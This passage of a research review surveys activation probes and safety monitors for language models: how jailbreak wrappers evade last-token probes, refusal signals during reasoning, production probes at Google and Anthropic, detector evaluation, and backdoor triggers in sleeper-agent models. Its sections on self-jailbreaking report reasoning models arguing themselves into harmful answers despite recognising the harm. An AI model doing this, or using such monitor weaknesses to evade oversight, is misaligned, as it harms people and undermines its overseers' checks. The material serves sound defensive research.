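*Before the Last Token* examines probes in the style of SafeSwitch, a safety system that classifies a prompt from the activation at its last token. The system switches on its refusal component only when the probe detects harm. The study trained its probes only on plain harmful and harmless prompts, then tested them on harmful requests with and without jailbreak wrappers.

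In Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and OLMo 3 7B, the probes flagged about 95% of the plain requests. When the same requests were inside wrappers, the probes flagged 72.2%, 86.9% and 63.6% of them, respectively. The probes also raised false alarms on 23% to 36% of the prompts in XSTest, a set of harmless questions that sound dangerous, so lowering the threshold would catch more jailbreaks but also raise more false alarms.

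Larger probes didn't solve the problem of detecting wrapped requests. Each probe first compresses the activation to 64 numbers. Using 1,024 instead improved detection by less than six percentage points in Llama, left it almost unchanged in Mistral and lowered it in OLMo.

The wrappers seem to move activations in directions that barely affect the probes. The study measured how much of the squared length of the average difference in activations between missed jailbreaks and harmless prompts lay within the 64 dimensions that the probe uses. The share was 2.4% to 3.5%, not far above the 1.6% expected for a random direction in these models' 4,096-dimensional activation space. For the difference between plain harmful and harmless prompts, the share was 9% to 13%.

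The study then applied the same probes at every token of the prompt. It found the original request word for word in 35% to 55% of the missed jailbreaks, depending on the model. In all of these, the probe's score passed the threshold somewhere in the request and fell below it by the last token. In Llama, the highest score within the request averaged 0.998 and the final score averaged 0.174. On plain harmful requests, the score stayed high to the end.

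A high probe score within a harmful request is weak evidence that the probe has detected the harm, so it does not show that the model recognises the harm while reading the request and loses track of it afterwards. The probe's highest score on each harmless XSTest prompt also averaged 0.998 in Llama, and a detector that takes the maximum over all tokens flags every jailbreak and every harmless prompt. The evidence is weaker still because the study trained the probe only on last tokens. A better test would put a harmless request in the same wrapper and compare the probe's scores on the tokens of the two requests.

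### Scoring the whole trajectory

Because single scores within a prompt were unreliable, the study looked at how activations change from token to token. It reduced each activation to 64 numbers using principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which data vary most. It then fitted two hidden Markov models, one to plain harmful prompts and the other to plain harmless ones. A hidden Markov model treats a sequence as switching between a few unseen states, in this case two. Fitting estimates which activations are typical of each state and how likely each switch is, and the fitted model then gives the probability of a new sequence.

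For a user message of $T$ tokens, let $\ell_{\text{harmful}}$ and $\ell_{\text{harmless}}$ be the log-probabilities that the two Markov models give to its sequence of reduced activations. The score is

$$s = \frac{\ell_{\text{harmful}} - \ell_{\text{harmless}}}{T}.$$

A positive score means the sequence looks more like a harmful prompt than a harmless one. If a 200-token message has log-probabilities of −15,800 under the harmful model and −15,900 under the harmless one, its score is 100/200 = 0.5. The study chose the threshold using only the plain training prompts.

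| Method | Model | Wrapped harmful requests flagged | Harmless XSTest prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe at last token | Llama | 72.2% | 23.0% |
| | Mistral | 86.9% | 32.5% |
| | OLMo | 63.6% | 36.0% |
| Highest probe score at any token | All three | 100% | 100% |
| Trajectory model | Llama | 98.1% | 9.5% |
| | Mistral | 97.0% | 15.0% |
| | OLMo | 97.0% | 6.0% |

The trajectory model caught 90% to 95% of the jailbreaks that the last-token probe had missed, with fewer false alarms. However, its score is an average over the message. If a request takes up 20 tokens of a 400-token prompt, the wrapper makes up the other 95% and may determine most of the score. The study did not test harmless requests in the same wrappers, so the trajectory model may be detecting wrappers rather than harmful requests. Scores were only weakly to moderately related to length within each set of prompts, but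 other differences between jailbreaks and ordinary questions could still affect them.

The study also didn't check whether the models answered the wrapped requests. It locates where a probe loses its signal, but the models may still have refused many of the requests the probe missed. It presents the trajectory model as a diagnostic tool, not a finished monitor.

### Concern while reading and refusal while writing

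*What the model knows but does not say* (Hauke, Clusmann and colleagues, 2026) compared requests that Google's Gemma 3 27B refused with ones that it answered. It used the method of Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, in which a second model translates activations into English. Gemma received 20 unsafe medical requests, such as requests to fabricate trial data, and 20 harmless medical questions. It refused 14 of the unsafe requests and complied with six. Another model then labelled the translation at each token as neutral, concerned about safety, or refusing.

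While the model was reading, concern appeared for 11 of the 14 requests it refused and for none of the harmless questions, but it also appeared for the requests the model went on to answer. Refusal language was present during reading for only five of the 14 refused requests. Once the model was writing, refusal language was present for all 14 and for none of the six requests the model answered.

Hauke and colleagues conclude that the commitment to refuse seems to form as the model generates its answer, but the timing of the signal doesn't establish this. They had the model choose its most probable token at every step, so each prompt could lead to only one answer and, in that sense, already settled the outcome. Translations made while a model is writing a refusal would also be likely to mention refusal regardless of when the decision was made. *Why2Speak* (2026) similarly warns that probes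 applied after a chain of thought may pick up information the model has just copied from its own text. The finding that concern doesn't guarantee refusal is more secure, though it rests on six answered requests.

### A drop at the end of reasoning

In *Refusal Falls off a Cliff*, Yin, Leong and colleagues (2025) used a linear probe to track a refusal signal through the reasoning of several models. Some were distilled models, which learn by imitating the written reasoning of a larger model such as DeepSeek-R1. The researchers trained the probe on final-token activations from both refusals of AdvBench requests and ordinary answers to UltraChat prompts, then applied it at every token up to the end of the reasoning.

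In models that often gave harmful answers, the refusal score rose gradually, stayed high for most of the reasoning, and then fell sharply at the fixed tokens that close the reasoning. Yin and colleagues call this drop the refusal cliff. It was largest in the deeper layers and small or absent in models with better safety records, such as Phi-4-Reasoning and Qwen3-Thinking. When the researchers cut the reasoning short and made the model answer immediately, the cliff shrank and refusals became more common.

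They then measured how much each attention head contributed to the score at the cliff. A small number of heads lowered it, and ablating 3% of heads reduced harmful answers to below 10% in poorly aligned models. This shows that the heads contribute to the failure, but not that they do so at the cliff, because the ablation scaled down their output at every token.

The probe's refusal examples all came from harmful requests and its ordinary answers all came from harmless ones. A high score during the reasoning could therefore mean that the model is processing a harmful subject, whether or not it is likely to refuse. The drop might then partly reflect the move from discussing the request to starting the answer. Safer models show no such drop, which suggests that this is not the whole explanation, but comparing refused and answered harmful requests in the same model would be a stronger test.

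### A collapse at the first word

Yang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *First Token Matters*, place the failure at the opposite end of the reasoning. They compared three models distilled from DeepSeek-R1 with ordinary chat models from the same families. In each chat model, they identified attention heads that contribute to refusal, ablated them, and used the resulting changes in activation to compute a refusal vector $v^{(l)}$ for every layer. The reading at token $t$ is the average over all $L$ layers:

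$$S_t = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{l=1}^{L} h_t^{(l)} \cdot v^{(l)}.$$

On harmful prompts, the reasoning and chat models had fairly similar readings until the first word of output, when the reasoning models' readings dropped and the chat models' stayed high. Yang and colleagues express how much the gap widened as a percentage of the average size of the readings just before and at the first word. The figure was 189% for the 8-billion-parameter Llama pair, 100% for the 14-billion-parameter Qwen pair and 20% for the 7-billion-parameter Qwen pair.

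Part of this gap comes from how the models begin their responses. Chat models often start a refusal with "I'm sorry", while reasoning models nearly always start with "Okay" or "Alright", even when they eventually refuse. Yang and colleagues also selected the refusal heads by their effect on whether the next word was "I" or "Sure", so their measure is closely tied to opening words. In the Llama-based model, the measure dropped noticeably on harmless prompts too. The drop therefore doesn't distinguish failures of safety training from refusals or harmless conversations.

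The size of the collapse also doesn't correspond to how unsafe a model is. The 7-billion-parameter Qwen model had the smallest widening, but it gave harmful answers to 49% of the requests in StrongREJECT, a set of harmful prompts, compared with 37% for the Llama model.

Interventions provide better evidence that the opening matters. Making the reasoning start with the word "Safety" lowered these rates to 20% and 4%. Adding the refusal vectors at the first token lowered them to 15% and 7%. Yang and colleagues also trained an artificial token to encourage safe reasoning. It reduced the Llama model's rate of harmful answers to 2% when placed at the start of the reasoning, compared with 42% for a token trained for the front of the prompt.

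These results show that a change at the first token can redirect what follows, but they do not show that the collapse caused the original failures. A neutral opening word would be a useful control. The artificial token was much less effective against jailbreaks. With it, 25% of attacks optimised by computer search still succeeded on the Llama model, down from 62%. Yang and colleagues suggest that such attacks interfere earlier, while the model is assessing the request.

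### Resampling the reasoning

Yamaguchi and colleagues directly tested whether reasoning affects refusal. For each of 2,446 harmful and borderline prompts, they generated five chains of thought, then five answers from each chain. An automatic grader scored every answer from 0 for a refusal to 1 for full compliance.

If a prompt led to two equally likely chains of thought, one always followed by refusal and the other always by compliance, the standard deviation would be 0.5 across all answers but 0 among answers that followed the same chain of thought. Such a drop shows that the outcome depends on which reasoning the model happens to write.

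| Model | Average standard deviation, prompt fixed | Average standard deviation, prompt and reasoning fixed |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 0.212 | 0.108 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 0.230 | 0.118 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.105 | 0.065 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.045 | 0.003 |

The researchers then selected prompts whose outcome varied widely between chains of thought but hardly at all within one. They sampled 32 such prompts for each of two models and generated ten continuations after every sentence. In the Llama-based model, most of the variation disappeared early, often after the first sentence. In OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B, it declined gradually through the reasoning.

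Small differences in an opening sentence could reverse the outcome. For one request about identity theft, the model mostly complied after openings that presented the question as something it was trying to work out itself, with average scores of 0.98 and 0.87 in two cases. When an opening described the request as coming from someone else, the model refused in all 15 continuations. These openings had broadly similar effects on the Qwen-based model, possibly because both models had learned from DeepSeek-R1.

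The timing results come from selected prompts, which limits how far they apply. On many other prompts, the model refused every time. Different chains of thought could all lead the model to refuse, so consistent refusals don't show that it decided before reasoning.

### Whether the three accounts conflict

| Study | What it tracks | Where the change appears |
|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues | Refusal vectors, compared with a related chat model | First word of reasoning |
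| Yin and colleagues | Score from a refusal probe | End of reasoning |
| Yamaguchi and colleagues | Outcomes of resampled continuations | Early in one model, gradual in another |

All three studies included DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, so their results can't differ only because they used different models. The studies mostly measure different things. The onset collapse and the cliff are changes in a signal, while resampling measures how likely each outcome is.

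Outcomes settle early, but the identity theft example suggests that this is not evidence for the onset collapse. Every opening sentence in that example began with "Okay", including those that led to refusal, so the rest of the sentence made the difference.

The refusal cliff is a drop in a signal at the end of the reasoning, so it can't mark the point at which compliance became likely if the outcome was settled after one sentence. But in the three distilled models, fixing the entire chain of thought left about half or more of the average variation, so some outcomes may still have been undecided when the reasoning ended. Some of this variation may instead reflect how specific or convincing the grader found each answer.

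Resampling also can't show what happens at the cliff. The probability of compliance changes only where the model could have chosen a different token, and the tokens that close the reasoning are fixed. Once the model starts writing them, resampling gives the same result before and after the remaining ones, whatever happens to the activations. The network could still turn a recognised harm into a compliant answer at those tokens. To test this, researchers would have to restore the earlier refusal signal there, leave every other token alone, and see whether the model refuses.

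### Self-jailbreaking

Sometimes a model argues for complying with a harmful request even though nobody has tried to manipulate it. In *Self-Jailbreaking*, Yong and Bach (2025) found this in models further trained on mathematics, science or code. The original models gave harmful answers to fewer than 5% of StrongREJECT prompts, while the reasoning versions did so for 60% to 95%. This self-jailbreaking appeared in 20% to 60% of the harmful cases, depending on the model.

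For example, when asked for a plan to steal customers' card details, one model reasoned that the user might be a security professional testing a shop's defences, although nothing in the prompt suggested this. In more than 85% of self-jailbreaking cases, the model's reasoning had correctly identified the request as harmful or illegal. *HarmThoughts* (2026), a benchmark that labels harmful behaviour in reasoning, distinguishes between overriding a refusal despite recognising the harm and recasting the request as acceptable. Both typically happen early in the reasoning.

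Yong and Bach examined 102 hand-checked cases from one model, s1.1-7B. They computed a compliance direction and a perceived-harmfulness direction from the model's original version, using system prompts that encouraged or discouraged each trait. When a sentence argued for compliance, they had the model rewrite it until it no longer did, keeping the earlier text the same. The original sentences raised the compliance reading by 3.1 on average and lowered the perceived-harmfulness reading by 2.9, while the replacements changed compliance by −0.2 and perceived harmfulness by 0.1.

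The replacements show that these sentences change the signals, but testing whether they also determine the outcome would require resampling the answer after each version. Steering gives more direct evidence about the outcome. Adding the perceived-harmfulness direction immediately after a self-jailbreaking sentence restored refusals, and stronger steering restored more. Intervention could therefore still reverse the outcome at that point, even if the model would rarely have refused without it.

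The model may also have been inclined to comply before it wrote any justification, and its arguments could be partly a result of that inclination. At the last token of the prompt, its compliance reading was strongly positive, while the original model's was strongly negative. After Yong and Bach added as few as 50 examples of safety reasoning to the training data, the model refused over 95% of harmful requests. About 37% of its safe responses still contained self-jailbreaking sentences, so a monitor that flagged every such sentence would often flag responses that ended in refusal.

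These harm readings fell, while the refusal scores reported by Yin and colleagues stayed high until the end of the reasoning. The results may not conflict, because the two studies used different directions, and the scores of a probe trained on harmful and harmless subjects could stay high as long as the subject remained harmful. Both accounts can explain why less reasoning leads to more refusals, since a shorter chain of thought leaves less room for rationalising, and cutting it short also reduced the cliff in refusal scores.

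### Predicting commitment from activations

A probe can predict an outcome well before it is settled. In *Therefore I am. I Think*, Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026) used a model's activations from before it generated anything to predict whether it would call an external tool. Steering along the corresponding direction reversed 7% to 79% of decisions, depending on the model and the test. The models often wrote reasoning that justified the new choice.

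A probe can also predict compliance by detecting the kinds of prompt that usually lead to it, much as the probes that Kirch and colleagues trained may have detected attack methods that usually work. Such a prediction can be correct before the outcome of an individual response is settled, so showing that a probe finds the point of commitment requires a different test.

*Beyond the Commitment Boundary* (2026) compares a probe's alarms with the commitment point, where a model settles on an answer during its reasoning. It reports how often the probe fires too early, never fires, or fires at exactly the right sentence. For a safety monitor, an early alarm may be useful if the model goes on to comply, but it is a false alarm if the model refuses.

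Merrill and Srivastava tried to predict the jumps in their deception experiments from activations. Their classifiers, trained on four settings and tested on a fifth, reached an AUROC of 0.65 to 0.71, compared with 0.47 to 0.54 for classifiers based on the words alone. Adding information about how attention shifted between sentences raised the AUROC to between 0.70 and 0.76. The activations therefore contained a weak signal of commitment that carried over to new settings. In some cases there may have been no single moment to find, because only 16% to 58% of deceptive chains of thought, depending on the model, contained a jump of more than 0.3.

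## Measuring a detector on new attacks and rare failures

A deployed monitor has to work at one fixed threshold, on attacks that nobody had collected during its development, and in traffic where nearly every conversation is harmless. Most published tests are easier. They draw training and test prompts from the same sources, use similar numbers of harmful and harmless prompts, and report accuracy or AUROC.

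### Holding out whole families of attacks

Setting aside a random share of the data, the usual way to test a classifier, makes the test too easy for jailbreaks because the same attack templates appear in both the training and test prompts. Separate datasets can also share templates. Kadali and Papalexakis tested their layer-skipping defence on 200 new prompts, but the jailbreaks among them came from the same collection that reportedly supplied the training jailbreaks.

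A stricter test leaves out one whole family of attacks at a time. For each family, the researcher does the following:

1. Set aside every prompt from that family, and choose the layer, token and other settings without it.
2. Train the detector on the remaining families and on harmless prompts.
3. Set the threshold on a second group of harmless prompts.
4. Measure recall on the held-out family, and the false-positive rate on a third group of harmless prompts that includes look-alikes.

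This gives a separate recall for each family. The lowest matters as much as the average, because attackers can choose whichever method gets through.

*Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks* (2026) applied this protocol to attacks that try to make a model reveal its system prompt. Its detector caught at least 99.9% of the prompts in each of four held-out families and raised no false alarms. Those attacks all have the same goal, which may make them easier to recognise than jailbreaks. Kirch and colleagues' probes typically averaged below 70% accuracy on held-out jailbreak methods.

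The result also depends on what the researcher counts as a family. *Machine Learning for Detection and Analysis of Novel LLM Jailbreaks* (2025) trained a text classifier repeatedly, leaving out one type of jailbreak each time. The classifier detected three of the held-out types almost perfectly, but all three belonged to a larger group called privilege escalation, so the training data still contained closely related jailbreaks. The more a type differed from the others, the less likely the classifier was to detect it. Researchers should therefore hold out related methods together.

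Detectors of plain harmful requests also need to be tested on whole datasets held out of training. Wang and colleagues trained probes that were nearly perfect on familiar data but detected only 0% to 43% of the harmful requests in two unfamiliar datasets. One probe, on Gemma 3 27B, did worse than chance, flagging 10% of the harmless instructions in the Dolly dataset and none of the harmful requests in HarmBench.

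On the harmless look-alikes in XSTest, these probes raised false alarms 40% to 80% of the time.

### Setting the threshold on ordinary traffic

To keep false alarms to a chosen share $\alpha$ of harmless prompts, a researcher scores a calibration set $C$ of harmless prompts and sets the threshold at the matching quantile:

$$\tau_\alpha = Q_{1-\alpha}\big(\{s(x) : x \in C\}\big).$$

With 1,000 calibration prompts and $\alpha = 1\%$, the threshold is a score that only ten of them exceed. The false-positive rate will stay near 1% only if later traffic resembles the calibration set.

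Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AUROC*, tested how well such thresholds hold up. They took four detectors that use a model's internal computation and ran them on four chat models and twelve families of jailbreak. When they set thresholds for a 5% false-positive rate on 200 Dolly instructions, a detector called MTK flagged 12% to 27% of real users' harmless prompts, depending on the model. Sampling error from using only 200 prompts could explain a rate of up to about 9%, but curated instructions also differ from what people type into chatbots.

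Setting the threshold on real users' prompts removed most of the false positives but also caused the probes to miss more attacks. For a linear probe on Llama 2, the false-positive rate on real traffic fell from 20% to 4%, and the average share of attacks detected fell from 95% to 71%. The table shows the probe's results on all four models with thresholds set on real traffic.

| Model | Average AUROC | Attacks flagged, 5% threshold | Attacks flagged, 1% threshold |
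|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0.950 | 70.5% | 36.3% |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.938 | 68.3% | 41.6% |
| Mistral 7B | 0.881 | 50.6% | 28.6% |
| Vicuna 7B | 0.889 | 40.3% | 18.8% |

The 41.6% for Llama 3 was the best average that any of the four internal detectors reached at the 1% threshold.

A detector with a high AUROC can still miss every attack at the chosen threshold. Suppose every prompt in an attack family scores higher than 92% of harmless prompts but lower than the top 8%. The AUROC is 0.92, yet a threshold with a 5% false-positive rate catches none of the attacks. MTK came close to this on Llama 3 with a family that appends an optimised suffix to the request. Its AUROC for the family was 0.918, but it flagged only 0.2% of the prompts. On Llama 2, a small change in the threshold raised MTK's recall for the same family from 11% to 100%, while the false-positive rate rose from 5.4% to 7.6%.

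Tehabsim and colleagues also showed how much examples from an attack family can improve a detector's recall for that family. MTK compares each prompt's activations with those of 1,600 reference prompts, half of them harmful. Replacing 200 of the harmful ones with prompts in the style of the suffix attack raised recall for that family on Llama 3 from 0.2% to 100%. Replacing them with other ordinary harmful prompts changed nothing. However, the suffix-style prompts lowered average recall for the other eleven families from 79% to 73%. On Mistral, a similar replacement cut that average from 47% to about 10% without improving detection of the suffix attack. Adding each newly discovered attack to a detector's data can therefore weaken its detection of other attacks, which only a test on all the families will show.

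### Comparing the detector with the text alone

A detector that reads activations should do better than one that reads only the prompt. Otherwise there is little reason to think it has found anything about the model's internal state. Wang and colleagues trained a naive Bayes classifier, which does little more than count words and short phrases, on the same data as their probes. On familiar data, the classifier was 84% to 100% accurate, usually above 95%, which was not far below the probes.

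The text can also reveal attacks that internal detectors miss. Tehabsim and colleagues included a filter based on perplexity, which measures how improbable a text is under a language model. On three of the four models, the filter caught every suffix-attack prompt at the 1% threshold, while no internal detector caught more than 0.2%. These prompts contain strings of nonsense characters, which are very improbable. The filter did much worse on attacks written in fluent language, and its average recall over the twelve families was 9% to 17%.

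Probes on activations sometimes outperform methods that read the model's text. *Can We Predict Alignment Before Models Finish Thinking?* (2025) used models' written reasoning to predict whether their final answers would be unsafe. A linear probe on the activations did this significantly better than people, large language models or text classifiers that read the reasoning. This is better evidence for an internal signal than a high score alone, because the text-based methods had access to the same reasoning.

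### Small samples and uncertain labels

Measuring a low false-positive rate takes many harmless prompts. If the true rate is 1%, a test on 500 harmless prompts will produce five false alarms on average, and anything from one to ten would be unsurprising. If a test on $n$ harmless prompts produces no false alarms, the true rate could still be as high as about $3/n$ (the upper end of a 95% confidence interval). The test of system-prompt attacks used about 1,000 harmless prompts for each family and produced no false alarms, which is compatible with a true rate of about 0.3%.

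For measuring recall on new attacks, the number of attack families matters more than the number of prompts, because five hundred prompts built from one template reveal little about recall on another. Tehabsim and colleagues note that their confidence intervals cover only variation within the twelve families. Random choices in building the detector also affect the results. MTK draws its reference prompts at random, and across 50 draws its recall for the suffix attack on Mistral ranged from 0% to 100%. MTK's published settings gave the highest average AUROC of all the draws on three models and the second highest on the fourth.

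A detector of successful jailbreaks is also hard to evaluate because an automatic judge, which can be wrong, usually decides which attacks succeeded. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (2026) compares six such judges and warns that they can disagree about whether a reply is a successful jailbreak. *JailMeter* (2026) tested the judge from HarmBench on labelled replies. The judge found 81% of the successful jailbreaks, but only 53% of the replies it marked as successful actually were. If its verdicts were used as the labels, a detector that flagged exactly the successful jailbreaks would appear to have a recall of 53% and a false-positive rate of about 6%.

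Some of this disagreement comes from definitions, since *JailMeter* requires a complete answer and other judges accept less. Kirch and colleagues also used a HarmBench grader and found that its labels agreed well with human labels on their data. But Tehabsim and colleagues read 40 replies that HarmBench's method had labelled harmful, and judged that only three contained harmful content someone could act on. Checking a sample of the labels by hand takes little work compared with the rest of such a study.

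### When one exchange in 100,000 is a failure

Recall and the false-positive rate don't depend on how common failures are, but the share of alarms that are real does. This share is called precision. For recall $r$, false-positive rate $f$ and a proportion $\pi$ of exchanges that are failures,

$$\text{precision} = \frac{r\pi}{r\pi + f(1-\pi)}.$$

Suppose one exchange in 100,000 is a failure, and a detector has 90% recall and a false-positive rate of 0.1%. Ten million exchanges then contain 100 failures, and the detector flags 90 of them. It also flags about 10,000 harmless exchanges, so only 90 of about 10,090 alarms are real, or about 0.9%. For half the alarms to be real at the same recall, the false-positive rate would have to be about 0.0009%, more than a hundred times lower.

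A second check can help a great deal. It has to examine only the flagged exchanges, so it could be a larger model that would be too expensive to run on all traffic. The table continues the example with two hypothetical second checks that each keep 90% of the real failures.

| System | Failures flagged | False alarms | Alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| First detector alone | 90 | 10,000 | 0.9% |
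| Second check clears 99% of false alarms | 81 | 100 | 45% |
| Second check clears 50% of false alarms | 81 | 5,000 | 1.6% |

The second check examines about 0.1% of the traffic. It can't recover the ten failures that the first detector missed, and it misses nine more, so total recall drops to 81%. Developers can compensate by lowering the first detector's threshold so that more exchanges reach the second check. The last row shows the results if both stages make similar mistakes. A second check that also reacts to alarming words will confirm many of the first detector's false alarms, so the two stages should ideally rely on different evidence.

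Rarity also makes recall hard to measure. At this rate, developers would have to search five million exchanges to collect 50 natural failures. They therefore measure recall on attacks that they or their testers stage, and real attacks may be harder or easier to detect.

### Google DeepMind's probes for Gemini

*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, January 2026) reports tests of probes under many of these conditions. The probes read the activations of Gemini 2.5 Flash at one middle layer to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. These requests are hard to detect because people who defend computer systems ask similar questions.

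The researchers trained most of the probes on about 3,200 examples, nearly all of them short, and tested them on kinds of input that differed from the training data. The attacks included known jailbreaks, conversations that became malicious over several turns, and attacks that Gemini 2.5 Pro had disguised as stories. Others were buried in prompts of computer code, which averaged more than 900,000 tokens. The harmless tests included ordinary traffic, long prompts full of code, and conversations about computer security.

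The designs differ mainly in how they combine the scores of individual tokens:

- A mean linear probe averages the scores over the whole prompt.
- A moving-average probe averages over recent tokens and takes the highest value it reaches.
- An attention probe computes a weighted average and learns which tokens deserve more weight.
- A MultiMax probe has several scoring heads, takes the highest-scoring token for each and adds up the results.
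- A rolling attention probe computes a weighted average within every window of ten tokens and takes the highest one.

Averaging token scores fails on long prompts because the harmless tokens outweigh the harmful ones. If 30 tokens of a request score 10 each and the prompt's other 899,970 tokens score −1, the average is −0.9996. Taking the maximum instead gives 10, but makes false alarms more likely on long prompts. If each harmless token independently has a one-in-a-million chance of scoring above the threshold, a harmless prompt of 1,000 tokens has a 0.1% chance of a false alarm, and one of 900,000 tokens has a 59% chance. Using a short window is a compromise, since several neighbouring tokens must score highly together to raise an alarm.

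| Classifier | Long attacks missed | Known jailbreaks missed | Story disguises missed | False alarms, long code | False alarms, security conversations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean linear probe | 99.1% | 70.5% | 47.6% | 0.5% | 8.2% |
| Moving-average linear probe | 1.7% | 3.0% | 14.2% | 13.6% | 75.4% |
| Attention probe | 87.9% | 2.4% | 43.4% | 0.0% | 3.3% |
| Attention probe, also trained on long prompts | 1.3% | 3.3% | 35.5% | 1.2% | 4.9% |
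| Attention probe, MultiMax scoring when tested | 0.0% | 0.8% | 3.9% | 44.0% | 70.5% |
| Rolling attention probe | 3.0% | 2.4% | 42.5% | 1.2% | 11.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, prompted to classify | 6.1% | 8.7% | 20.7% | 0.7% | 19.7% |

The mean probe missed only 14% of short, undisguised attacks, so a test on those alone would not have revealed its failure on long prompts. The rolling attention probe, which Kramár and colleagues selected for further experiments, nearly eliminated this failure without any long training examples. Training an attention probe on long prompts worked about as well but took 22 times the resources of training on short ones.

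No classifier was best on every test. The one that missed the fewest attacks flagged almost half of the long harmless prompts. Any overall ranking therefore depends on how much weight each kind of error gets. Kramár and colleagues weighted false alarms on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as missed attacks and set the thresholds on separate validation data. With these weights, the prompted Gemini 2.5 Flash had an error of 2.04% and the rolling attention probe 2.64%. When they cut the weight of missed attacks to a fifth, the probe had the lower error, at 0.88% compared with 1.32% for Gemini.

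Some of the differences are also uncertain. The false-alarm rates for security conversations are all multiples of 1/61, so this test set probably had 61 conversations. If so, the rolling attention probe's 11.5% rate represents seven false alarms, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 6% to 22%. To allow for luck in training, the researchers trained each probe from 100 random starting points and kept the version with the lowest validation error. The best new designs reliably beat the simple probes, but none reliably beat the others.

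Kramár and colleagues also combined the probe with Gemini 2.5 Flash, which classified only the prompts that received intermediate scores from the probe. Sending about 8% of prompts to the larger model produced a lower error than either classifier alone, although the error bars were wide. The work informed the probes that Google now uses in Gemini. However, its methods did not significantly reduce the success of attackers who adapt to the defence. Optimising against a detector can weaken it, whether this is done by an attacker or happens as a side effect of training.

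### Anthropic's token-by-token probes

The Gemini probes check the request, while a probe that Anthropic published in the same month also follows the reply as the model writes it. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, trained it to detect exchanges about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It reads activations from every layer of Claude Sonnet 4 and produces a score $z_t$ at each token. To keep one odd token from causing an alarm, training uses the average over the last 16 tokens:

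$$\bar{z}_t = \frac{1}{16}\sum_{k=0}^{15} z_{t-k}.$$

The training labels apply to whole exchanges, which creates a difficulty. A harmful exchange may open with several harmless sentences, and penalising the probe for giving them low scores would teach it to flag harmless text. Cunningham and colleagues therefore weight the error at each token by

$$w_t = \frac{e^{\bar{z}_t}}{\sum_{t'} e^{\bar{z}_{t'}}}.$$

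If an exchange had only two positions, with scores of −2 and 3, the weights would be 0.007 and 0.993. The probe can therefore give the harmless opening of a harmful exchange a low score with almost no penalty. In a harmless exchange, a single confident false alarm accounts for most of the penalty, which suits a system that stops the reply at the first alarm.

The researchers compared the probe with two fine-tuned language models that classify the text of the exchange. They set each classifier's threshold so that it would refuse 0.1% of the conversations in WildChat, a collection of real chatbot traffic. The test used about 7,000 exchanges from people hired to attack the system, none of whom had contributed to the training data. The probe missed about 1.4% of attacks, fewer than the smaller language model and almost as few as the larger one, a version of Claude Haiku 4.5. Using fewer layers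 made the probe worse.

Holding out attackers is a weaker test than holding out attack families, because different attackers may use the same methods. The probe also flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the language models did. Even if the refusal rate on general traffic is 0.1%, it can be much higher for chemists.

The probe's great advantage is that it needs little extra computation, because the model has already computed the activations. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe on all layers of a 27-billion-parameter model needs about 377,000 operations per token. Running a separate four-billion-parameter classifier takes about 8 billion, or 21,000 times as many.

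Combining the probe with the Haiku classifier worked better than using either alone or combining the two language models. The probe's scores were less correlated with the language models' scores than those were with each other, which makes the probe more useful as a second check. The researchers chose the combination weights on the test data, which could have inflated the result, but equal weights did nearly as well.

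Anthropic then ran a two-stage system on Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic for a month without letting it block anything. Its first stage, a probe, sent about 5.5% of traffic to the second stage, and the whole system flagged 0.05%. If one exchange in 100,000 were harmful, at most 2% of those flags could be correct. That may be acceptable if a flag only ends a reply, since only one exchange in 2,000 is affected, but not if each flag starts an investigation of a user.

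Attackers made about 198,000 attempts against this system and found one serious vulnerability, a rate of 0.005 per thousand attempts. The rate for an earlier two-stage system without probes was 0.009. Cunningham and colleagues describe the new system as the most robust they tested, but one vulnerability is too few to establish this. At the earlier system's rate, attackers would have found one or none in 198,000 attempts about 48% of the time. There is much stronger evidence that the new system uses far less compute.

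OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (October 2026) lists activation probes as the first layer of the company's internal monitoring, followed by a model that reviews what the probes flag.

### Why a detector of harmful content need not mark a failure

The Gemini probe's labels record whether a request is harmful, not whether Gemini would fulfil it, so the probe should raise an alarm even when Gemini is about to refuse. It therefore fails the first of the six tests for a signature, which requires separating successful attacks from failed ones.

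Anthropic's probe comes closer because it also covers the reply, and instructions for making a weapon are a failure wherever they appear. But a language model produced the probe's training labels by judging the text of each exchange. The probe learned to predict those judgements from activations, and its training did not require it to detect why Claude had answered. A similar probe might work just as well on a model with no safety training. This is not a drawback for a company that wants to block such text.

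A developer can count successful jailbreaks by combining a detector of harmful requests with a check on whether the reply complies. This works without an internal signature of failure, but only after the model has started to answer. It also requires a harmful request to detect, so it can't replace probes for reward hacking.

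## Finding a hidden trigger that nobody has seen

The detectors in the previous section all analyze conversations that contain an attack. An investigator who suspects a backdoor may have the complete model but no such conversation. The model refuses harmful requests and passes its tests because none of the test prompts contains the trigger. The investigator has to find the trigger, or at least evidence in the model that one exists.

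### A model with two behaviours

Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, define a backdoored model, or "sleeper agent", as one that switches between two behaviours:

$$p_\theta(y \mid x) = \begin{cases} p_\theta^{t}(y \mid x) & \text{if } T \in x \\ p_\theta^{b}(y \mid x) & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

Here $x$ is the input, $y$ is the output, and $T \in x$ means the input contains the trigger $T$. The model follows the planted behaviour $p^t$ when the trigger is present and its baseline behaviour $p^b$ otherwise.

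The attack success rate is the share of prompts with the trigger that produce the planted behaviour. The false trigger rate is the same share for prompts without it. A perfect trigger would have rates of 100% and 0%. All the models that Bullwinkel and colleagues trained to repeat a fixed phrase came close, with attack success rates of at least 96% and false trigger rates of at most 7%.

Trying every possible trigger is impractical. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are $10^{25}$ five-token strings. Any search therefore has to rely on assumptions about how the attacker planted the backdoor or what the backdoor does.

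### Anthropic's sleeper-agent probes

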